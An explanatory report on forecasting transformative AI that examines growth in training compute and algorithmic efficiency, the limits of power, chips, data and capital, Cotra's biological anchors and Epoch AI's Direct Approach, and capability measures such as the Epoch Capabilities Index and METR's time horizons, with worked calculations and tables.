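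If it does hold, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is used for comparison. Many recent Transformers use mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token and roughly doubles efficiency at any scale. If developers kept using that design and only trained larger models each year, the models' efficiency would grow 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM but would stay constant relative to an ordinary Transformer.

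If algorithmic progress depends on scale, a slowdown in compute would slow it too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which training compute sets a limit on capability. With compute fixed, better algorithms raise capability only until it reaches that limit. Reality is probably less extreme. Ho points out that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explain this more easily than dependence on scale does.

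Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency include better data, because they count every gain that compute doesn't explain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the effects of better data and better training recipes. They took a public recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. At 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. If these gains were independent, they would multiply to 44-fold. The measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, so the two seem to overlap.

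The result may not apply to the largest models. A small model benefits a lot from carefully chosen text because it has little capacity, whereas a large one can absorb more low-quality material. Many improvements in recipes also made huge training runs possible, which an experiment at 10^19 FLOP can't detect. The split still matters for forecasts because developers can filter the same internet only so many times, and Patel and Han did not test whether AI-written text can make up for this limit.

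### What training compute leaves out

Training compute has become a weaker measure of AI progress as more of the gains have come from post-training and inference. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. Training compute alone would therefore make GPT-5 look like a step backwards.

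Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated that the first reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics benchmarks as much as they would have with 10 times the pre-training compute. This gain doesn't appear in the compute data, so the standard method counts it as algorithmic efficiency. But part of it came from using more compute for each answer, which users pay for every time.

Developers can also make the opposite trade, using more training compute to make a model cheaper to run. They often do this by training a small model on far more data than would be ideal for its training budget. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can reduce the compute needed to run a model by about a factor of 10. Two models with equal training compute may therefore differ widely in ability, price or both.

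A better record would have separate series for pre-training compute, reinforcement learning compute and the compute used per task. Companies publish too little for outsiders to build the reinforcement learning series, but prices help in estimating compute per task. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and that algorithmic progress accounted for about 3-fold a year after allowing for cheaper hardware. Chip sales also understate growth in the supply of compute for running models. In the year to November 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

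### Limits on growth to 2030 and after

Fivefold annual growth from 2025 to 2030 would multiply training compute by about 3,000. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes a study commissioned by Google DeepMind that looked for bottlenecks before 2030 and judged that each could probably be overcome. Sustaining growth after 2030 looks much harder, and some signs of strain are already visible.

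AI draws tens of gigawatts of electric power worldwide, about as much as New York state. OpenAI expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts and its capacity then grows 2.5-fold a year, it would need almost 190 gigawatts by the end of 2030, more than a third of average US electricity use today. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so forecasters can already identify most of the sites that will matter in 2028. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024 and is now 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If it is the largest then, the doubling time will have lengthened to about eleven months.

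The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Leading developers have increased their computing power faster than this by taking a larger share of the total. If the top two had 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadrupled it every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 40 percent after two and a half years and more than 80 percent after five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the supply of chips. Developers also need these chips to serve customers. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated that demand for AI output was growing about 10-fold a year, while the capacity to supply it was growing 3-fold to 4-fold.

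Longterm Wiki puts the stock of high-quality text at about 300 trillion tokens and projects that developers will use it up between 2026 and 2032. Training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, a developer that used 30 trillion tokens in 2025 would reach the limit in about two and a half years. It could then reuse text, generate more with AI, or rely further on reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. These options make data a less definite limit than power or money.

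Capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1 percent of world output. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed that capital spending by five large cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Further growth would then depend on reserves, borrowing or new investors. Once leading developers can no longer increase their share of total compute, fourfold annual growth in their compute would require capital spending to rise about 2.7-fold a year, even with chips improving by 49 percent a year. At that rate, spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would become nearly $20 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of today's world output, which the world could afford only if economic growth accelerated greatly.

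A slowdown in spending would slow the growth of training compute well before stopping it. The cloud companies' capital spending has been growing about 70 percent a year. Combined with chips that improve 1.49-fold a year, this gives growth of about 2.5-fold a year (1.7 × 1.49), which matches the growth in chip sales. That is a reasonable guess for the growth of training compute once developers can no longer give training a larger share of their compute or train for longer. If spending then stopped growing, better chips alone would still increase compute about 1.5-fold a year. The table shows how long effective compute would take to grow another 1,000-fold in each case if algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year, and if it slows to 1.5-fold, as it might if many gains depend on scale.

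| Growth in training compute per year | Years to 1,000-fold, algorithms at 3-fold | Years to 1,000-fold, algorithms at 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (recent trend) | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 2.5-fold (spending up 70 percent a year) | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| 1.5-fold (flat spending) | 4.6 | 8.5 |

If spending stays flat, a given increase in effective compute takes nearly twice as long as on the recent trend, and more than three times as long if algorithmic progress also slows. In a forecast based on effective compute, a slowdown concentrates the probability of transformative AI arriving in the years before the slowdown. If it hasn't arrived by then, each later year brings a smaller increase in effective compute and probably a smaller chance of arrival, unless AI speeds up research or economic growth enough to compensate.

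## Estimating how much computing power a capability requires

Growth rates alone don't give a date. A forecaster also needs to know how much compute a capability requires, and can then work out when the supply will be large enough. Both quantities are uncertain, so the answer is a probability for each year:

P(affordable by year Y) = P(compute required in year Y ≤ compute available in year Y)

Forecasters can extrapolate the supply of computing power from its historical record, but nobody has yet trained a transformative AI, so they derive the amount it would require from an analogy or from theory.

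### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to estimate the compute needed to train transformative AI (TAI) by analogy with the human brain. The brain proves that some amount of computation can produce general intelligence. That amount can reasonably be counted in several ways, and each gives an "anchor" for the compute that training would have needed with the methods of 2020.

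The lifetime anchor counts the computation one human brain performs from birth to age 32. At 10^15 FLOP a second for 10^9 seconds, this comes to 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, mainly because engineered systems tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. The evolution anchor counts the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm. Together they would have performed about 3 × 10^24 FLOP a second, or 10^41 FLOP over roughly a billion years.

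The three neural network anchors use the brain's speed. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need 10^16 FLOP for each second of thought at human pace, ten times her estimate for the brain. Judging by existing designs, such a model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, or weights. Its training compute is then

training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples

Larger models need more examples. In Cotra's central estimate, ten times as many parameters need about six times as many.

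The most uncertain term is the number of seconds per example, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length. It measures how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse, and is different from METR's time horizon. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback within about a second, and one that answers customer service calls gets it within a few minutes at most. But a model that must learn to master new skills over many months might need examples that each last a year. The medium-horizon anchor's median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP corresponds to roughly 10^14 examples of about nine hours each.

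Real training would mix short and long examples, and the proportions strongly affect how much computing power it needs. Suppose a fixed share of the data can come from the shortest tasks, the same share of the remainder from the next shortest, and so on. With a share of 80 percent, Cotra calculates an effective horizon of 15 minutes. With 20 percent, the horizon is 4.4 years, so training needs about 150,000 times as much computing power.

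The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed and the long horizon but assumes only 750 million parameters, one for each byte in the human genome. Cotra was skeptical of it because the same reasoning implied that a system with a mouse's ability to learn would have cost about $2 million to train in 2020, yet nobody had built one that could pick up a complex new game within minutes.

| Anchor | What training must match | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Probability |
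|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation up to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like model, examples of up to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like speed, genome-sized set of parameters | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like model, examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like model, examples lasting about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
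| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | Not estimated | 10% |

The probabilities are Cotra's judgement of which anchor best describes the smallest training run that would work. She also ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP, the compute used to train DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of anything up to 10^27, because if so little compute were enough, some company would probably have done it already. This correction removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's distribution and moved its median from 10^27 to 10^28.

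### From the requirement to a median of 2052

To project the supply of computing power, Cotra assumed that compute per dollar would double every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, both up to a limit. Cotra also assumed that spending on the largest training run would be $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's output.

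As a rough example, a developer spending one percent of US output in 2050 could buy about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. AlphaStar cost about $1 million, or one dollar for every 10^17 FLOP, and thirty years of cheaper chips would multiply the FLOP per dollar by about 4,000. One percent of US output would be about $500 billion if the economy grew 3 percent a year. That budget would cover the medium-horizon requirement, which better algorithms would have cut about a thousandfold or more, to 3 × 10^31 FLOP at most, but not the long-horizon requirement, which would still be at least 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

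The affordable anchors together have 65 percent of the probability. But each anchor is a distribution that spans many factors of ten, and much of that range is still unaffordable in 2050. The full model gives a 47 percent chance that the compute will be affordable by then. It gives 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and 78 percent by 2100.

Developers might build the AI later than the date when they can afford the training run if they lack the data or run into regulation, or earlier if they find a cheaper route. Cotra thought the model gave too much probability to early dates and too little to late ones, and she rounded her median to 2050. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, recalls that 2050 was close to her overall view at the time and moves her median to 2040.

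### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in 2023, estimates the compute needed to train a language model whose scientific writing people can't distinguish from a scientist's, without using the brain as a reference. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains the method's main assumption, that a model whose output is indistinguishable from an expert's is as competent as the expert.

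The calculation uses a scaling law, an equation that DeepMind researchers fitted to more than 400 language models in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. N is its number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in its training data, and E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other letters are constants. The excess loss, L − E, is also the average evidence that each token gives an ideal judge who is trying to identify the writer. To go from even odds to 90 percent certainty, the judge needs ln 9, or about 2.2, units of evidence. Human judges use evidence less well and need more text, by a "slowdown factor" s:

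tokens a human judge needs = s × 2.2 / (L − E)

If developers balance model size and data well, DeepMind's constants give an excess loss of about 1,070 × C^−0.1535, where C is training compute in FLOP. Suppose a scientific paper has 10,000 tokens and s is 50. For a judge to need the whole paper, the excess loss must fall to 0.011, which takes about 3 × 10^32 FLOP.

Because the exponent is small, this estimate is very sensitive to its assumptions. If the model has to fool the judge for ten papers instead of one, the compute requirement rises by a factor of about 3 million. Nobody has measured the slowdown factor, and an error in it would change the requirement just as sharply. With Epoch AI's own settings, the median date for transformative AI is 2033. When Convergence Analysis made the text ten times longer, the median moved to 2057. When it assumed instead that human judges are only two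 to five times slower than ideal ones, the median moved to 2076.

The scaling law is uncertain too. Epoch AI later found that DeepMind's published constants didn't fit DeepMind's own data. Convergence Analysis put corrected constants into another version of the model, which had different settings and a later starting date, and that version's median forecast moved from 2054 to 2044.

Epoch AI treats the compute requirement as an upper bound, since an AI could transform science without being able to imitate scientists perfectly. That is reasonable if the main assumption holds. But a human judge who can't repeat the experiments might accept a convincing paper with false results, so fooling the judge could be easier than doing the science.

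### The same gap at different growth rates

A simpler calculation isolates the effect of the growth rate. If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, then

years to cross = gap in orders of magnitude ÷ log10(annual growth factor)

GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor is about 11.5 orders of magnitude higher. Counting better algorithms as well as more training compute, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the growth that Cotra expected at 3.6-fold a year and the actual growth at 10.7-fold. (By coincidence, its figure for actual growth without better algorithms is also 3.6-fold.) Closing the gap takes nearly 21 years at 3.6-fold growth (11.5 ÷ 0.556) and about 11 years at 10.7-fold (11.5 ÷ 1.029). The table also includes 2.5-fold growth, which is roughly the product of Cotra's assumptions for the years just after 2025.

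| Anchor | Gap from 2020, in orders of magnitude | Crossed at 2.5-fold | Crossed at 3.6-fold | Crossed at 10.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5 | 2033 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 8 | 2040 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Medium horizon | 11.5 | 2049 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 15 | 2058 | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 18 | 2065 | 2052 | 2037 |

The medium-horizon date is close to Cotra's published median if growth is 2.5-fold. Even the evolution anchor becomes reachable before 2040 at the actual growth rate, if growth can continue that long.

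Reaching the medium-horizon anchor in 2031 would take a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, with better algorithms making up the rest of the compute requirement. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that a US network of data centers could have enough power for runs of 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP, so the 2031 run looks possible. Reaching the long-horizon anchor in 2035 would take more than 10^31 FLOP, well beyond that range.

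Evidence so far counts against the lifetime anchor. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its data trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. With algorithms improving threefold a year since 2020, the same training would have taken about 2 × 10^28 FLOP with 2020 methods, slightly above the lifetime anchor's median. AI has not transformed the economy since then on anything like the scale of the industrial revolution.

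### Assumed and actual growth

In a 2025 report card, John Crox checked the inputs to Davidson's 2023 model, which builds on Cotra's. Scott Alexander applied Crox's figures to Cotra's report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He found that she had been close on spending and hardware prices but had ignored the growing length of training runs. She had also badly underestimated algorithmic progress, assuming that efficiency would improve by about 30 percent a year when it improved by about 200 percent.

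| Input | Growth per year that Cotra assumed | Measured growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | About 3-fold to 2025, then 1.4-fold | About 2.5-fold |
| Compute per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.4-fold to 1.5-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |

Cotra's spending forecast was accurate only up to 2025. She expected growth to slow sharply after that, but so far it hasn't. Crox used the 2.5-fold rate, and the newer estimate is 3.5-fold. For algorithmic progress, Cotra relied on the AlexNet result but assumed an even slower rate, because she thought a transformative task would be harder to make progress on than a narrow benchmark. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

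Alexander reports that Davidson's model originally gave a date in the early 2040s but gives about 2030 once Crox corrects its inputs. Faster growth alone moved full automation of the economy only to late 2034. Crox also reduced the compute requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, because he judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. That figure is far more speculative than the growth rates, so the 2030 date is weaker evidence than it first appears.

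### Three objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long warned about AI's dangers, rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay. He thought the anchors gave no information about what an AI would need, and that new paradigms would make the calculation irrelevant. Nobody could build an airplane in 1900 and many people could by 1920, a change that no steady rate of improvement describes. He expected AI much earlier than Cotra did. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's first review of the debate, notes that he had offered a bet at even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

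Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that most of this criticism concerned assumptions the report didn't make about how people would develop transformative AI. His *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends a more modest use of the report. If training a very large model is one way to get transformative AI, the date when somebody can afford to train one is a rough upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive, and a cheaper method would only make it arrive sooner.

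Since then, developers have kept scaling up the same basic kind of network. Alexander counts this in Cotra's favor and considers the reasoning models of 2024 too small a change to be a new paradigm. This is debatable, because reasoning models get better results by using more compute for each answer, and Cotra's model has no term for that. Either way, Yudkowsky's expectation of an earlier date has held up better than Cotra's forecast. He argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find something faster first. Existing methods have progressed faster than Cotra expected, so the early date looks right even though no new paradigm was needed.

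Alexander points out that removing every anchor except the medium-horizon one barely changes the result. Any error in the nematode estimate therefore matters little, but the medium-horizon anchor could still be wrong. Kokotajlo took a middle position in the comments on Cotra's announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*. He compared the framework to a climate model and recommended it to everyone, though he thought the compute requirement should be substantially lower. Someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can also use the framework by entering a different requirement and a different rate of improvement. But because it can accommodate almost any view, the framework can't be evidence for one date over another.

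The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model's complexity was misleading because one assumption determined the result. If computing keeps getting cheaper under Moore's law (the long-running trend towards more transistors on each chip), someone can eventually afford almost any requirement. Alexander replied that a forecast can reasonably assume a trend will continue and still be useful for calculating when it will reach a threshold. Hardware prices then stayed close to Cotra's forecast. The algorithmic forecast, which nostalgebraist had said almost in passing rested on very little research, turned out to be wrong. He was right that one or two numbers determined the result, but he had mainly doubted the hardware trend.

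Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, accepted the framework but thought it overconfident. Cotra used a distribution for the compute requirement but single values for hardware prices and algorithmic progress. Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* gives 2025 to 2040 as the most likely period for transformative AI, with extra probability on later dates for disruptions such as wars and pandemics. Cotra had varied her inputs, offering 2040 and 2080 as the earliest and latest plausible medians, and gave readers a spreadsheet for testing their own inputs. Still, her published distribution gave less than a 10 percent chance of transformative AI arriving by the dates many forecasters now give as their medians.

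### Testing which inputs matter

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a forecast changes when its inputs change. The simplest version varies one input at a time. With the medium-horizon anchor and 3.6-fold growth, a tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the crossing date by 1.8 years. Raising algorithmic progress from 1.3-fold to 3-fold a year moves it by about eight years. The compute requirement would have to be wrong by a factor of about 30,000 to move the date as much. Cotra devoted most of her report to the requirement, understandably, since it was so uncertain, but the same effort spent on the algorithmic rate would probably have improved the date estimate more.

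Varying one input at a time still understates the uncertainty. Suppose the gap is between 8 orders of magnitude (the short-horizon anchor) and 15 (the long-horizon anchor). With growth fixed at 3.6-fold a year, the crossing falls between 2034 and 2047. If growth could be anywhere from 2.5-fold to 10.7-fold, the range widens to 2028 to 2058. Forecasters who give every input a distribution get a range like this, including the early dates that someone preparing for transformative AI most needs to consider.

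The ranges can be too narrow. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put superforecasters' 2022 predictions into Cotra's model but kept her compute requirement. The median date moved from 2050 to about 2090, mostly because the superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years. The date ranged from 2065 with their most aggressive inputs to after 2100 with their most conservative. But their median forecast for the most expensive run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, which was already too low in 2023. A range that reflects disagreement within one group can easily exclude the actual outcome, so it is worth comparing it with the historical record and outsiders' views.

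Errors can also all push a forecast in the same direction. Cotra's main mistakes all made her date later, whereas a forecaster who treats inputs as independent expects some mistakes to cancel out. The inputs to AI progress probably aren't independent, because impressive results attract money, which pays for both chips and researchers. Sampling spending and algorithmic progress, so that high values of one tend to come with high values of the other, gives more probability to both very early and very late dates.

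## Measuring capability so that it can be followed over years

Training compute measures what developers put into a model. Forecasters also need a record of what models can do, and most of that record is benchmark scores.

### Why single benchmarks make short series

A benchmark distinguishes two models only if one can answer questions that the other can't, so its scores carry almost no information when nearly every model fails or nearly every model passes. AI now moves from failing to passing very quickly. When ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, came out in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported that people could solve all of it and that frontier models scored under 1 percent. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 99.9 percent. It also reported a score of 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of mathematics problems that Ho and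 colleagues had placed among the hardest benchmarks in late 2025.

Even an unsaturated benchmark can mislead. According to ARC Prize, a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one. A series that mixed the two setups would show progress that hadn't happened. Published questions can also leak into training data, so that a model recalls an answer instead of working it out. And companies train for the skills that popular benchmarks test. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better than their other scores would predict on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some Gemini models did the reverse. They call this only weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes more for code.

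### Joining benchmarks on one scale

One remedy is to combine many benchmarks, so that a new one takes over as an old one saturates. Epoch AI does this in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the method of the *Rosetta Stone* paper. The method gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The function σ is the logistic curve, an S-shape that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope α is steep for benchmarks whose questions are all about equally hard and shallow for those whose questions range from easy to very hard.

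Models that have taken two benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have taken only one of them. Suppose that both slopes are 1 and that an old model scores 50 percent on an easy benchmark. A newer model scores 88 percent on the easy benchmark and 50 percent on a hard one. Because σ(2) is about 0.88, the newer model is 2 units above the old one, and the hard benchmark is 2 units harder than the easy one. A third model that takes only the hard benchmark and scores 88 percent is therefore 4 units above the old model, even though the two have no benchmark in common.

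Ho and colleagues estimated all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with three scores or fewer because these would have connected the benchmarks only weakly. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set both by giving WinoGrande, an old benchmark of ambiguous sentences, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published ECI uses the same statistical model but rescales the results to larger, more convenient numbers.

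Although the calculation doesn't use dates, the ability of the best models rises roughly linearly over time, by 0.55 units a year (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A year's gain is about the gap between GPT-4.5, at 2.09, and GPT-5, at 2.65. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, it would raise a score from 50 to 63 percent.

Describing progress with a single rate hides changes in pace. On the ECI, frontier progress became about twice as fast in early 2024. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimates Anthropic's pace has since doubled, based partly on the company's internal version of the index. That estimate relies on unreleased models, however, and someone looking only at public models could see one large jump and otherwise the same trend.

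The index's main weakness is that it reduces ability to one number. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on software benchmarks alone Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra by 167 to 164. The scale is also least certain at the top, because few models do well on the newest benchmarks, which makes the difficulty of those benchmarks hard to estimate. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates it.

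In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that claims such as "AI is improving exponentially" need a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. No measure of AI capability has this property. The logistic formula makes the units consistent for predicting scores, but it can't show that a step from 2 to 3 matters as much in the world as a step from 1 to 2.

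### Timing people to measure machines

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI agent completes with a stated probability. Length is measured by the time a skilled person needs, which makes the unit easy to understand. The time horizon agrees fairly well with the scale developed by Ho and colleagues, who found that ability on their scale explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Their conversion formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, and METR's estimates are 2.3 hours on an older set of tasks and 3.6 hours on a newer one.

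*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, RE-Bench has a few long problems in AI research, and SWAA contains very short software tasks. To find how long a task takes, METR pays professionals to attempt it as fast as they can. These professionals have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task's length is two hours. If nobody has completed the task, a researcher estimates its length.

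An agent then tries each task several times, and METR records each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve that it fits to these results:

P(success) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50 percent horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the bracket is zero and the probability is one half. Setting the probability to 80 percent and solving for t gives

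80 percent horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Suppose an invented agent makes 40 attempts at each of four task lengths.

| Human time | Successes out of 40 | Success rate | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 36 | 90% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 32 | 80% | 76% |
| 4 hours | 18 | 45% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 10 | 25% | 23% |

A computer search finds that h = 3.9 hours and β = 0.85 make these results most probable. The 80 percent horizon is then 3.9 × (1/4)^(1/0.85), or about 46 minutes. The agent has an even chance of completing a task of nearly four hours, but someone who needs it to succeed four times out of five would have to limit it to tasks of about 46 minutes or less.

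METR's real calculation also gives less weight to each task that belongs to a family of similar tasks. To get a confidence interval, METR repeatedly resamples its task families, tasks and attempts, and recalculates the horizon each time. The interval therefore shows how much the result depends on which tasks are in the suite.

### The measurements so far

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the suite to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With the new suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent and that of one GPT-4 version fell by 57 percent, though most new estimates stayed inside the old confidence intervals. In March, METR removed a term that had made the fitted curves too shallow, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent.

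The figures for the first four models in the table are from January. Those for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and those for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Year | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March version) | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
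| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The doubling time depends on where the series begins. Starting from 2019, METR found that the horizon doubled every 196 days, or grew by a factor of 3.6 a year. Starting from 2023, the doubling time is 131 days (a factor of about 7 a year), and from 2024 it is 89 days (a factor of about 17). On the old task suite, the doubling times from 2023 and 2024 were 165 and 109 days, so some of the apparent speed comes from the choice of tasks.

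METR published results from a new suite on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon grows about tenfold a year. This is slower than the 89-day doubling, but the two figures come from different suites, so they don't establish a slowdown.

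### How precise the horizons are

The longest tasks have the most influence on the horizons of the strongest models, and METR knows least about them. In the January suite, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30. A model that can do all of them would get the same results whether its horizon was 40 hours or 400. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

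The human times are noisy as well. METR calculates that 80 percent of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Many of the longest recorded times are probably too high, which inflates the best models' horizons. If the invented agent's 16-hour tasks really took 8 hours, its 50 percent horizon would be 3.1 hours instead of 3.9. One correction METR tried would cut frontier models' horizons by about 30 percent, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

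Other errors push the horizons down. METR counts only successful human attempts, so its times leave out the people who found a task hardest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that including failed attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. That makes sense, because multiplying every human time by the same factor shifts the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, which could have happened if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

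The shape of the curve can also give a model a shorter horizon for doing better. The formula makes success on very short tasks almost certain, so when a strong model fails a few of them, the whole curve has to flatten to fit those failures, and a flatter curve reaches 50 percent at a longer task length. METR showed this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better, and its 80 percent horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. Reasonable alternative curves lower recent 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent. The 82 tasks of under four minutes can distort the horizon of a model as strong as Opus 4.6, even though, as *You're gonna need a bigger boat* points out, they give almost no information about such a model.

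A handful of tasks can change a result just as much. About 15 percent of the suite is public, and when METR left those tasks out, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to a little over 7. For most models the difference was within 10 percent. A drop like that could mean the model had trained on the public tasks, but Anthropic told METR it hadn't. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, whose problems reward making a program faster or more accurate, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at such work elsewhere too.

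Equal multiples of human time also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so part of the fast growth measured since 2024 may reflect the time scale more than improvement in the models. The ECI doesn't use human times, yet it accelerated at around the same date, which suggests that the speed-up wasn't only an artifact of the scale.

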